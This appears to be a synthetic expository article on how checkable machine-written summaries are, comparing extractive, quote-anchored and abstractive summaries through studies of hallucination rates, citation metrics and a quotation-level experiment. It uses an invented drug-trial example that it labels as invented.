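# Fluency and checkability in machine-written summaries

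## What makes a summary checkable?

A summary is checkable to the extent that a reader who has the source text can find out, quickly and correctly, whether the two agree. Much of this depends on how closely the summary keeps to the source's wording. Large language models now summarize news articles, research papers, meetings and medical consultations, often for people who will never open the source. These summaries usually read smoothly, but some contain mistakes, and nothing in the prose marks where the mistakes are.

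### One trial, three summaries

An extractive summary consists only of sentences or passages copied from the source. A quote-anchored summary presents its content in marked, word-for-word quotations joined by a few added words. An abstractive summary restates the source in new words. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) place texts like these on a five-level scale from copying to free rewriting, though they studied machine-written answers to questions rather than summaries. They require quotations to match the source exactly, stand clearly apart from the unquoted words, and keep the meaning they had in context.

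The following example is invented. Suppose that a report on a drug trial contains four sentences:

> Researchers gave 400 adults with chronic knee pain either the drug or a placebo, with 200 in each group. After twelve weeks, pain had fallen in 61% of patients on the drug and 55% on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. Nausea was more common on the drug.

A placebo is a dummy treatment. A difference is "not statistically significant" when chance alone could easily produce one of that size. With 200 patients in each group, a drug that did nothing would still show a gap of six points or more, in either direction, in roughly one trial out of five. Researchers usually want that figure below one in twenty before they call a difference significant.

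An extractive summary of the report might run:

> After twelve weeks, pain had fallen in 61% of patients on the drug and 55% of patients on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant.

A quote-anchored one:

> The researchers found that "pain had fallen in 61% of patients on the drug and 55% of patients on placebo".

And an abstractive one:

> Over twelve weeks, the drug relieved knee pain significantly better than placebo. About six in ten patients who took it improved.

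The abstractive summary wrongly reports a non-significant difference as significant. Everything in the quote-anchored summary is correct, but it omits the sentence about significance, and without that sentence 61 against 55 looks like a modest success. The extractive summary keeps the sentence but omits the nausea, which may matter to some readers.

### Kinds of error

A claim is a statement in a summary that can be true or false of the source. A sentence can contain several claims. "Over twelve weeks, the drug relieved knee pain significantly better than placebo" contains at least three: the period was twelve weeks, more patients improved on the drug, and the difference was significant. Only the last is wrong. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. A claim that the source contradicts or does not support is usually called a hallucination.

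"Significantly better" is a contradiction. If the summary had called the drug "a common arthritis medicine", that would be an unsupported addition, because nothing in the report confirms or contradicts it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which bring in material from outside. The two distinctions don't match exactly. One of their intrinsic cases is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentioned both Khan and the office but did not confirm that he had held it.

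Omission is harder to point to because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, the missing fact leaves no text to inspect. A source can fully support a summary that still lacks a decision, qualification or quantity that the meaning depends on. Misleading selection is a related problem, in which each statement follows from the source but the choice of statements leaves a wrong impression, such as when a summary quotes "61% of patients on the drug" without the placebo figure. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, found such cases even in summaries made of sentences copied from the source. The same cut can be both an omission and a misleading selection, as when a summary drops the sentence on significance and a reader concludes that the drug works.

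### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right. It can therefore be faithful but false if it repeats an error in the source, or true but unfaithful if it corrects one.

A summary can be true but unfaithful to its source. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election. Both the journalist's own one-sentence summary and a machine's supplied "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing such additions when they are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had not agreed on this. Whether such additions count as errors affects how reliable human summaries look beside machine ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with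 those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. When only the source counted as evidence, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one collection, news stories that explain scientific papers to the public. They recovered once the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge, because the human writers had added true background. Someone checking a summary against its source, though, has as much trouble with a true addition as with a false one, because they can't confirm or rule out either from the source.

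The reverse case is a faithful summary of a misleading source. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* defines "spin" as reporting that presents a treatment as beneficial although the main result was not statistically significant, or that draws attention away from that result. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reproduce a real abstract that comes close to the invented trial. The study compared two breast cancer treatments and found no significant difference in the time before the disease progressed, but the abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it. A neutral rewrite concludes that the treatment was not more effective. A summary that copied the original conclusion word for word would be faithful but would give readers a wrong idea of the trial.

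Rewording a spun abstract does not remove the spin. Yun and colleagues had 22 language models write plain-language summaries of 30 spun abstracts and neutral versions of the same 30. Three models then rated how beneficial each treatment seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they scored treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the raters were also models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer systems or human readers. Whatever the model or reader, comparing a summary with its source cannot expose a fault that the source shares.

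### The "according to" test, and two ways to count

The usual test of whether a source supports a claim comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A claim passes if an ordinary listener would accept it with "According to the source" in front. "According to the trial report, about six in ten patients who took the drug improved" passes, but "According to the trial report, the drug relieved knee pain significantly better than placebo" fails. The test allows some inference. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The claim must also make sense by itself, so raters first read the text without the source and say whether they can tell what it means. "He was 25 years old" fails this first step unless something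 nearby shows who "he" is.

The quote-anchored summary could pass or fail this test. Pain did fall in 61% and 55% of patients, according to the report. But Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to count a text as "not fully attributable" if it was misleadingly worded or lacked important context, so a strict rater could reject the summary, though only after reading beyond the quoted sentence. The test also deliberately ignores the quality of the source, so a summary of a spun abstract can pass as easily as a summary of a sound one.

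Many systems attach citations to their sentences. A citation is a form of attribution, a link from a claim to the passage offered as its support, and researchers score citations with two fractions:

- citation coverage = sentences whose claims the cited passages all support ÷ all sentences
- citation precision = citations that support at least one claim in their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose both sentences of the abstractive summary cite the report sentence that gives the two percentages. That sentence supports "about six in ten patients who took it improved" but not "significantly better". Coverage is therefore 50%, because only one of the two summary sentences is fully supported. Precision is 100%, because both citations support at least part of the sentence they are attached to. The citation on the faulty sentence supports the twelve weeks and the higher share of patients who improved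 on the drug. A reader who saw only the precision score would not know that the summary contains an unsupported claim.

These are the definitions that Worledge and colleagues use. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, but they call coverage "citation recall" and have a stricter rule for precision. Under their rule, a citation that supports only part of a sentence counts only if the sentence's citations together support the whole and none of them does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and cholesterol, and one web page supports each half, both citations count. In the trial example, the citation on the faulty sentence would not count, and precision would drop to 50%. The word "precision" can thus mean rather different things in different studies. The two measures also need to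 be used together, since a system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high coverage but very low precision. Neither measure detects omissions, so the quote-anchored summary, with one sentence and one accurate citation, scores 100% on both.

### What the reader has to do

A full check of one statement involves five pieces of work, and the three kinds of summary save the reader different amounts of it.

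| Step | Extractive | Quote-anchored | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the claim | No help | Some help: quotation marks set off the content | No help |
| Find the passage | Short: search for the exact words | Short: the same search | Long, unless the summary links to the passage |
| Compare the two | Almost nothing to compare | Only the joining words | Every word |
| Read the passage in context | Full work | Full work | Full work |
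| Look for what is missing | Full work | Full work | Full work |

Software for checking summaries tends to follow much the same division. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits each summary sentence into claims, retrieves passages for each claim, and labels the evidence as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. It also lays out the source documents on a map, where a cluster of documents with no summary sentence nearby points to a topic the summary skipped.

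Readers seldom care about everything in a sentence, so they need a way to pick out the claim they want to check. In *LAQuer* (2025), a proposal for tracing machine-written text to its source, the reader highlights one fact, and the system has to find the support for that fact alone. For example, if a summary says that a knee drug beat placebo over twelve weeks, a reader can check whether the drug beat placebo without also checking the duration.

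Rewording adds the most work when the reader compares a summary with its source. The reader must decide, for example, whether "relieved" means the same as "pain had fallen", or whether "about six in ten" is a fair rendering of 61%. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of source links in summaries for analysts, warned its raters that a fluent statement may differ from its source sentence in slight ways that are easy to miss at first glance, and told them to read as if they were proofreading. An exact quotation removes nearly all of this work, though Worledge and colleagues point out that the reader must still make sure the quotation keeps its original sense. They measured the reader's effort as checking time, which is how long a person takes to decide whether a sentence's citations support it.

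The raters of source links also saw the sentences immediately before and after each cited one. In the trial report, that would be enough for a reader to notice what the quote-anchored summary leaves out, because the sentence on significance comes directly after the quoted one. If that information were in a table twenty pages later, reading around the quotation wouldn't reveal the omission, and the reader would have to go through the report and check whether the summary contains each important fact.

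This last step is hard for machines too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models as checkers of clinical notes, using pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. A score of 0.5 means that the checker did no better than a coin flip at rating the flawed note below the sound one. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. It helped to list the facts in the source first and then look for each one in the note, which turns a search for something absent into a series of ordinary comparisons. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, though knowing what a clinical note ought to contain may have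 helped them.

### Readers who are not experts

A specialist in joint pain might doubt the abstractive summary without opening the report, because she knows the drug or similar ones. Most readers lack that knowledge and have to compare the summary with the report. If the comparison is too laborious or they skip it, they miss the error.

*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested how far slanted text can sway lay readers. In the trials, 900 people, nearly all patients, read a news story about a treatment, either with its original spin or rewritten without it. For stories about late-stage trials, readers of the spun version rated the chance that the treatment would help at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the neutral version. An earlier experiment with cancer researchers, described in the review *‘Spin’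 in published biomedical literature*, found a difference of only 0.71 points. Expertise probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison is loose because the researchers read scientific abstracts, which contain less spin than news stories and more of the figures that a reader could use to resist it.

In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, lay participants often recognized inaccurate advice, but they were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low in risk. Explanations from a machine do not reliably reduce over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze, where finding a path is slow but checking one that someone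 has drawn is quick. Five of the 29 experimental settings they tabulated used explanations that allowed this kind of check, and those were the only settings in which the explanation clearly helped person and machine together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, knowing the published results, so the pattern is suggestive but is not a test of the theory.

They count a passage extracted from a trusted source, offered in support of a simple factual answer, as an explanation that allows verification. A quotation in a summary can work the same way for the claim it supports, but only if the reader understands the quotation. Someone who takes "significantly" to mean "by a lot" and sees 61% and 55% beside it may decide that the summary exaggerates a little and miss that it reverses the finding.

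## Does rewording a source add errors?

Rewording a source can add errors, such as turning "not statistically significant" into "significantly better". A model that only copies sentences can't make that mistake, though it can leave out an important sentence. It is harder to say how often rewording causes errors, because published error rates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 3% to about 70%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the documents chosen and in what each team counted as an error.

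### How often, and out of what

Vectara, a software company, ranks language models by how often their summaries of articles contain hallucinations. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) had people mark the errors in summaries of conversations. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked summaries of science for only one kind of error, conclusions broader than those in the source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covers news but tests answers to questions instead of summaries.

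| Study | What the models wrote | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries of over 7,700 articles, late 2025 | A detection program scores the summary below 0.5 out of 1 | 3.3% of summaries (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 answers from four free assistants, May and June 2025 | A journalist finds a significant problem with accuracy | 20% of answers |
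| Ramnath and colleagues | 192 summaries of conversations, by Llama 3.3 70B | An annotator finds something added, altered or wrongly connected | 70.3% of summaries |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of 100 medical abstracts by each of six models, March 2025 | The summary draws a broad conclusion and the abstract does not | 14% of summaries (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 71% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

All of these models now have successors. The rates are also calculated per summary or answer, so a summary with one wrong word counts the same as one with five wrong sentences.

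Vectara instructs the models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and stay under a fifth of the original length. Its articles range from news stories to technical manuals. Error rates rose with the length and complexity of the article, as expected. More surprisingly, stronger models did worse than some small ones. The error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, was about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%. A program counted the errors, and programs like this have weaknesses. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges this and introduces a second judge that uses examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

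A different benchmark can give the same model a quite different failure rate. Google DeepMind (2024) built FACTS Grounding from 1,719 requests, each with a document to answer from. Three language models judge every answer, and an accurate answer still fails if it doesn't address the request, so the benchmark's scores are not comparable with Vectara's.

The 70.3% for conversations is based on a strict standard. The annotators counted any explanation from outside the conversation as a hallucination, even a correct one, such as a definition of something the speakers had mentioned. They also counted exaggerations. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison too, so the figure may reflect this model as much as the difficulty of summarizing conversations.

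Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions. That figure covers several kinds of problem, though reporters often quote it as a rate of factual error. Sourcing problems, which include missing links and links to irrelevant pages, were the most common, at 31% of answers. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and some of those had nothing to do with rewording. For example, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, an answer that an old web page could fully support.

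Other cases in the EBU and BBC report are simple rewording errors. One article suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked preparation, but ChatGPT changed this to "experience". According to a White House page, the United States had imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini wrote that the tariffs were on "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". Each answer keeps the source's topic and most of its vocabulary, and a reader who knew the story only from the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

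In the BBC's part of the study, the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem of any type fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026, so they are best read as describing free assistants in mid-2025.

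### Invented content and missing content

The study of conversations also compares invention with omission. Ramnath and colleagues measured omission at two levels. At the lenient level, a summary failed only if it skipped an entire turn of the conversation, other than a greeting. At the harsh level, it failed if it left out even one detail. For example, a summary that mentioned the roasted beets in a recipe but left out the potato salad would fail at the harsh level.

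The lenient measure found an omission in 29.7% of the summaries, and the harsh one in 73.4%. Invented or altered content, at 70.3%, was either more than twice as common as omission or slightly less common, depending on the measure. The lenient figure is more useful because, as Ramnath and colleagues concede, the harsh measure comes close to penalizing summaries for condensing the source at all. But the lenient measure misses many omissions that readers would care about. For example, a summary could mention every turn of a medical consultation and still leave out the dose of a drug. What a summary has to keep depends on who will use it, and the annotators had no particular user in mind.

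The turns that the summaries skipped were mostly from the middle of the conversation, and material from outside the conversation tended to appear in the summaries' last sentences. The summaries were two to nine sentences long, and when a type of error occurred in one, it usually affected only one sentence.

Models also tend to add unsupported claims when they summarize clinical trials. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 200 trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries. Giving the models related medical literature raised an automatic faithfulness score by 0.013, which was statistically significant but too small for a reader to notice.

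### Conclusions that grow

In summaries of science, rewording often broadens a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes: turning a result about the people in a study into a statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

In one example, the abstract of a paper on the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added a claim about safety, which the abstract's conclusion had not mentioned.

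Other cases look harmless. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and a summary put this in the present tense, as "does not significantly increase", which many readers would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader statement, so their rates include changes that would mislead nobody.

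Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had broad ones. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 narrow conclusions (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones (15%). If rewording changed conclusions at random, the two percentages should have been closer, as they were for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broadened 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%). The counts are small, but they suggest that the tendency to broaden conclusions depends on the model and isn't an automatic result of rewording.

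People can reword a source without broadening its conclusions much. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of them in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have broadened the conclusions more.

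Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies did not reliably help. With that instruction, DeepSeek's rate on the medical abstracts rose from 29% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, worked better. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a common setting for chat. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

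Some exaggeration comes from the choice of which part of a paper to summarize. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. A summary could therefore match the abstract and still overstate the paper. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

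Much newer models still overstate what papers establish, at least when they give advice about the literature. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not have seen. The models claimed 43 times that an existing paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. Separate checks of the cited papers found 34 of these claims wrong.

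The 79% figure covers a small and selected group of claims. On questions that Zyskind had built by changing only one part of a published study, most such claims were right. When he asked the models to check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They could often tell what a paper had covered, even though they had described it wrongly in a flowing answer. Part of the difference may come from better evidence, because the separate checks supplied the full text of the paper where it was available.

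### The trade-off curve

To find out whether rewording itself causes errors, researchers need to vary the amount of rewording and keep everything else the same. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) came close to doing this with an earlier generation of models.

They measured copying in two ways. "Coverage" is the percentage of words in a summary that come from the source. It is called "word overlap" here to avoid confusion with citation coverage. "Density" is the average length of the stretches copied from the source. A summary that rearranges the source's words one at a time has high word overlap but low density, while one made of whole sentences copied from the source is high on both.

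High word overlap with a source does not guarantee faithfulness. Every word in the sentence "Pain had fallen in 55% of patients on the drug" appears in the report on the invented knee trial, but the sentence is false because 55% was the placebo figure.

Still, as models copied more from the source, their headlines were also more often faithful to it. Ladhak and colleagues trained BART, a small language model of the time, to write headlines from the first sentences of news articles in the Gigaword collection. They sorted the training examples into four equal groups by how much the human-written headline copied from the source, and trained a separate version of BART on each group. They also trained a baseline version on all the examples. For each of 200 articles, three crowd workers judged whether each version's headline was faithful.

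| Training examples | Word overlap | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the most rewording | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All examples (baseline) | 76.1% | 83.3% |

Plotting the four quarters gives the trade-off curve, which shows how faithful a system becomes just by copying more. A method that improves faithfulness beyond this should land above the curve, with fewer errors than a system that copies equally often. The baseline falls below the curve because it copies slightly more than the third-quarter version but is less faithful.

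Extra copying would have improved faithfulness at least as much as loss truncation, a method of the time that drops the training examples hardest for the model to fit. Loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised word overlap from 76.1% to 79.6%. On a straight line between the two most extractive versions on the curve, that much overlap corresponds to about 87.8% faithfulness.

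Ladhak and colleagues then tried to make headlines more faithful than the curve predicts for a given overlap. They generated a headline from each of the four versions, used a program to score the four for faithfulness, and kept the most reworded one that passed. These headlines were 84.2% faithful at an overlap of 64.6%, where the curve predicts about 82%. With 200 articles, a lead of two or three points could be partly luck. The evidence was stronger when they used human judgments to choose the headlines, which were then 98% faithful at an overlap of 63.6%. For nearly every article, then, at least one of the four headlines was faithful, and the faithful ones often reworded a good deal, so rewording made errors more likely in these models but not inevitable.

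The training data may also explain part of the link between rewording and errors. Journalists wrote the original headlines with access to the whole article, but the model was given only the first sentence. Headlines that shared few words with that sentence may have included facts from later in the article, and a model trained on them would learn to add facts that weren't in its input. If so, some of the errors on the left of the curve came from the training data and not from rewording itself.

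### Does the link hold for newer models?

There is little evidence on current models, and it is mostly indirect. A proper test would have one current model write summaries at several levels of copying and have people check them all against the same sources. Ladhak and colleagues' results can't replace such a test, because today's general-purpose models learn to summarize differently from a small model trained on headlines.

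Vectara's ranking doesn't show whether rewording adds errors either. The company reports each model's error rate, how often it produces a summary, and how long its summaries are, but not how much they copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite might have the lowest error rate because it understands articles well, or because it stays closer to their wording. The trade-off curve was designed to separate these two explanations, but applying it requires a measure of how much the summaries overlap with their sources.

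The findings on science summaries suggest that rewording still carries a risk. A model that copied the dulaglutide conclusion exactly could not have dropped the dose from the middle of the sentence or added "safe". But the same findings suggest that the risk varies by writer, since expert writers and some Claude models reworded findings with much less broadening. When Liu and colleagues checked claims in summaries by humans and more recent models against outside knowledge, the human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, across four automatic measures. This comparison tests truth more than faithfulness to the source, but it also suggests that rewording need not reduce accuracy.

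A model may also reword a source when it appears to quote it. Among the 1,053 news answers that contained a direct quotation, EBU and BBC found significant problems with the quotations in 12%. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often, to 20% for Gemini. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the union leader Sharon Graham told the BBC that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity reworded this but kept the quotation marks, writing that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". Having software copy quotations directly from the source, instead of asking a model to type them out, would rule out this error.

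### One thousand claims

An error rate per summary doesn't show how many individual claims are wrong. Suppose each summary makes ten claims, and each claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a summary has no errors is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

At Gemini 3 Pro's rate in Vectara's test, 86.4% of summaries are free of errors. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.864 gives a *p* of about 1.5%, or roughly 15 wrong claims among the 1,000. At the rate in the study of conversations, 29.7% of summaries are free of errors, so *p* is about 11% and roughly 114 claims are wrong. Neither figure includes omissions.

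A reader who checked one random claim in each summary would make 100 checks. At the lower rate, they would find one or two of the 15 errors, and after dozens of clean results they might reasonably stop checking. At the higher rate, they would find about 11 errors and miss about 100. Long and complex articles produce more errors, so some summaries will have more than others. If errors cluster in a few summaries, the same share of faulty summaries contains more wrong claims than calculated here.

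## What does keeping to quotations cost and save?

Quotations should make claims faster to check because they leave little rewording to compare with the source, so readers can check more claims before losing patience. But they also limit a summary to sentences written for another purpose, and often for other readers. Worledge and colleagues measured both effects. They had GPT-4 write several versions of the same answer, from near-total quotation to free rewriting, and asked people to rate the versions and check them against the sources. The texts were answers to questions, not summaries, which affects some of the results.

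### Five levels

In their scheme, a sentence *u* cites a set *Q* of word-for-word quotations from the sources, and the five levels differ in how *u* relates to *Q*. In the table, *Q* ⇒ *u* means that the quotations entail the sentence. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that they entail each other, so they carry the same information.

| Level | What the writer may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Copy a passage | *u* is itself the one quotation in *Q* |
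| Quoted | Join marked quotations with a few words | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quotation in *Q* |
| Paraphrased | Reword, but add and drop nothing | *Q* ⇔ *u* |
| Entailed | Reword, drop details and draw conclusions, but add nothing | *Q* ⇒ *u* |
| Abstractive | Do all of this and add claims without a citation | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* |

In this reference, an abstractive summary is any summary written in new words, so it could belong to any of the last three levels.

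In the invented knee trial, pain fell in 61% of patients on the drug and 55% on placebo. A paraphrase of that sentence has to keep both figures. An entailed sentence can drop one, so "pain fell in about six in ten patients who took the drug" is allowed, even though it leaves out the placebo result. "The drug worked significantly better" could appear only at the abstractive level, as an uncited claim.

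GPT-4 did not always meet these conditions. One question asked it to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader. In the quoted answer, the church "is governed by a bicameral General Convention". In the paraphrased answer, it "is led by a big meeting called the General Convention", and in the entailed one, it "is like a big team that makes decisions together". The entailed answer adds that the members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", but the quotation it cites mentions only "shared authority", under which some members could still be outvoted. The level names therefore describe the instructions GPT-4 received, and some of the sentences it wrote belong at a different level.

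### The experiment

The 480 questions came from four sets. One contained real Google searches, and another contained such searches with "Explain to a third-grader" in front. Questions in the third set required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, for instance to work out whether two films had directors from the same country. The fourth set paired consumers' medical questions with passages from the health website WebMD.

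For each question, GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. In the answers they kept, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks, and the average quotation was 14.5 words long. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer at the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive levels without seeing the source passages again. These versions started from the same evidence, so the differences between them come mainly from the rewriting. The extractive version was a list of source passages, each about 1,000 characters long.

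Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and then Vertex, a Google tool, searched for passages that supported each sentence. The other was the public version of Google's Gemini from August and September 2024, which also added at least some of its citations after the text was written.

The raters were 31 crowd workers who had passed a screening test and received personal feedback on it. They first scored each answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for perceived usefulness, with the citations hidden. They then decided for each sentence whether the cited passages supported everything in it. A timer recorded how long each decision took. No worker checked the same question at two levels, because the second check would have been easier.

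Some people read faster than others, so the researchers divided each time by the worker's own average for quoted sentences. For example, if a worker averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences and spends 28 on a paraphrased one, the paraphrased sentence scores 1.4.

### Time saved

Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the checking time. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the paraphrased answers were supposed to contain the same information as the quoted ones. They were also about the same length (60 words against 57) and had only slightly more citations per sentence. The people checking them therefore probably spent most of the extra time working out whether the new wording meant the same as the original.

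Sentences by GPT-4 with Vertex took the longest to check, about three times as long as quoted ones. This is partly because each citation is another passage to read, and those with citations had 3.14 on average, compared with 1.19 in quoted answers. But the number of citations doesn't fully explain the checking times, because Gemini never gave more than one per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than the entailed ones, which averaged 1.90. Errors didn't cause the pattern either, since checking time also rose with rewording among sentences that their citations fully supported.

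Entailed answers averaged 33 words, a little over half the length of the quoted ones. But where every sentence had a citation, checking an entire entailed answer took at least as long as checking a quoted one.

Software had matched the quotations in the quoted answers to the sources, and the instructions told workers to trust that every quotation was word for word, so workers only had to consider whether the context changed the meaning. Real products may lack this advantage. The news assistants that EBU and BBC tested sometimes reworded what they put in quotation marks. Readers of such a product also have to compare the quoted words with the source, so the quotations save them less work.

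The workers also saw the cited passage highlighted beside the answer at every level. Someone with only a long document would have to find the passage first, which is quicker for a quotation, so the gap between quotation and paraphrase might be wider than 40% for them.

### Support that looks complete

Rewording also made unsupported sentences more common. The third column of figures below gives the share of sentences that their citations did not fully support, and the last column leaves out sentences with no citation. Both columns come from counts that Worledge and colleagues published with their analysis of failures.

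| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Not fully supported | Not fully supported, but cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 56.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 83.2% | 13.5% |

Readers can spot a missing citation at a glance, but they have to open a citation to find that it supports only part of its sentence. Entailed answers had about one and a half times as many unsupported sentences as quoted answers, but nearly four times as many whose citations supported only part of the sentence.

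Citation coverage was 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini, counting only sentences that needed a citation. Rewording does not explain most of this low coverage. GPT-4 could in principle reword just as freely when it developed abstractive answers from quotations, and about three quarters of the sentences in those answers had full support. Choosing the passages before writing seems to have made much of the difference. Most of Gemini's failures were sentences with no citation, which may still be true.

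### The 200% figure

Fluency and perceived usefulness both rose as answers moved away from the sources' wording. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness increased by "over 200%" from the extractive lists to GPT-4 with Vertex. That can't be a rise in the average rating, because the scale runs from 1 to 3. The average could rise by at most 200%, and only if every list scored 1 and every GPT-4 answer scored 3.

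They do not explain the calculation. They may have shifted the scale to start at zero, or compared the shares of answers with the top rating. Either could produce a much larger percentage from the same ratings. For example, a rise in the average from 1.4 to 2.4 is an increase of 71%, but if the scale is shifted down by 1 to start at zero, the same rise is from 0.4 to 1.4, an increase of 250%. The direction of the result is credible, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how they calculated it.

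The figure is also weak evidence about quotation, because the extractive lists it starts from averaged 236 words and often included irrelevant text around the useful part. An extractive summary made of a few well-chosen sentences would probably have scored better.

Quoted answers did much better than the lists. Of 554 ratings of quoted answers the researchers sampled, 410, or 74%, were already a 3. Even if all the others were a 1, the average would be about 2.5, and a perfect system could raise it by only 21%. Quoting did make answers somewhat less useful, but far less so than you would expect from the "200%" figure.

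When a quoted answer fell short of the top usefulness rating, its paraphrased version got the top rating 65% of the time and its entailed version 90%. Some of this improvement is probably luck, because these answers were selected for their low ratings, and a second rating of the same text would sometimes have been higher.

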